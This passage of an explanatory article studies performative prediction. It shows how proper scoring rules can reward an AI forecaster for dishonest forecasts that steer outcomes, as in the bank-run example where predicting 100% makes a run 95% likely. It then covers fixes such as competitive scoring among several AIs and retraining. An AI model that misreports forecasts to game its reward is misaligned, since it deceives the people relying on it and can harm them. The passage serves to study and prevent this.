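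The forecast of 10.5 is both stable and optimal, because publication shifts the profit without adding or removing any uncertainty. For probabilities, the two usually differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The table gives the average penalty under the Brier score:

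| Published forecast | Chance of the event after publication | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

A forecast of 83% scores best, even though it is nearly 7 points too high. It pushes the event's chance further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict and raises the score by more than the exaggeration lowers it.

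### How badly proper scores fail

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that the coin example is typical. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after it is published. For every strictly proper score, some situations have exactly one honest forecast, but another forecast scores better. If people's reaction to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the possible range.

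Even an honest forecast can be harmful. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI says *p*, the chance of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts come true exactly: 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the Brier score to this formula gives the following penalties:

| Published forecast | Chance of a bank run after publication | Average penalty |
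|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, so the reward gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes a bank run less likely. A forecast of 100% scores best, and it makes a run 95% likely.

The error depends on the AI's influence, meaning how far the chance of the event moves for each point the forecast moves. Under the Brier score for a yes/no question, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most this influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the coin, this gives 0.2 × 33, or about 7 points, which matches the error in the table. If the chance moved by only a hundredth of a point for each point of forecast, the best-scoring forecast would be off by at most half a point.

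For yes/no questions, a specially designed score can make the error arbitrarily small if the trainer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence on the outcome. But the penalty for the same misreport must then be enormously larger at some probabilities than at others, so a model would learn very little where the penalty is small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a theoretical setting where the user can also carry out audits. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. This limit applies to forecasts of a share price, which has far more than three possible values.

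They also simulated questions with five outcomes and random reactions. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. The reactions were strong. The simulations also calculated the best forecast directly instead of training a model to find it, so they measure the incentive rather than how a real forecaster would behave.

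A training method can avoid the incentive by treating the outcome as fixed while it improves the forecast, as ordinary retraining does. Retraining fits the forecast to the outcomes that occurred and ignores that a different forecast would have led to different outcomes. If it converges, it converges on an honest forecast. Which honest forecast it reaches depends on where it started, so a newspaper's AI that began at 20% would end near 10%, and one that began at 70% would end near 90%.

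### Making forecasters compete

Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the death rate is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, so only 20% die, while a forecast of 20% doesn't trigger it, so 90% die. Ordinary training would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. An AI that found the best-scoring forecast would say exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the care, and 90% of these patients would die.

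The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each decision. The honest forecasts are a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it, and both stay accurate after the doctors read them. But only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. If the AI claims that more than 90% would die even with extra care, the doctors withhold it, and the AI's 90% forecast receives an average Brier penalty of 0.09. Honest forecasts would lead the doctors to give extra care, and the average penalty would be 0.16, because an outcome with a 20% chance is harder to predict than one with a 90% chance. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the user always takes the option that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this kind of manipulation by a single forecaster.

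Hudson's solution is to question two or more AIs and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, every AI's score improves, and the subtraction cancels the gain. Suppose one AI falsely claims that 95% of patients would die with extra care, and another honestly says 20%. The doctors act on the more hopeful forecast and give the care. The dishonest AI's average penalty is 0.72 and the honest AI's is 0.16, so the honest AI does better by 0.56.

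Hudson proved that when all the AIs know the true probabilities, this scoring leads the user to the best decision and rewards honest forecasts about that decision. No other kind of score that treats all outcomes alike can do so. Forecasts about the options the user doesn't choose can still be somewhat wrong, unless the user sometimes picks an option at random.

In a toy experiment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models to exploit their influence on a simulated user. With an ordinary score, the models' forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

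Hudson also tried to correct models that had already learned to manipulate. Training them as if on historical data, where forecasts have no influence, reduced the manipulation. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further. The models were small and their world was artificial, but the results show that training can produce manipulation when the reward includes the forecast's effect, and that changing the reward can remove it.

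The competitive score has the same form as the advantage in RLOO, the algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Group comparison should therefore give some protection in ordinary forecasting too. Suppose a trainer publishes one rollout's forecast of 90 dollars, which cuts the standard deviation of the share price to 15 as before, while the other rollouts forecast 100. All the forecasts are scored against the same, less variable price. The forecast of 90 has an average squared error of 325 and the others have 225, so training makes 90 less likely. An algorithm that compared the 325 with the usual 400 on other questions would make 90 more likely.

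Group comparison can still reinforce a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose that publishing a forecast of zero always bankrupts the company, and the trainer publishes the forecast from one of four rollouts, chosen at random. If only one forecast is zero, a nonzero forecast is published three quarters of the time. The three nonzero forecasts are then closer to the outcome, so training suppresses the zero. If three forecasts are zero, training reinforces the zero. A model that starts with sensible forecasts would therefore tend to keep them.
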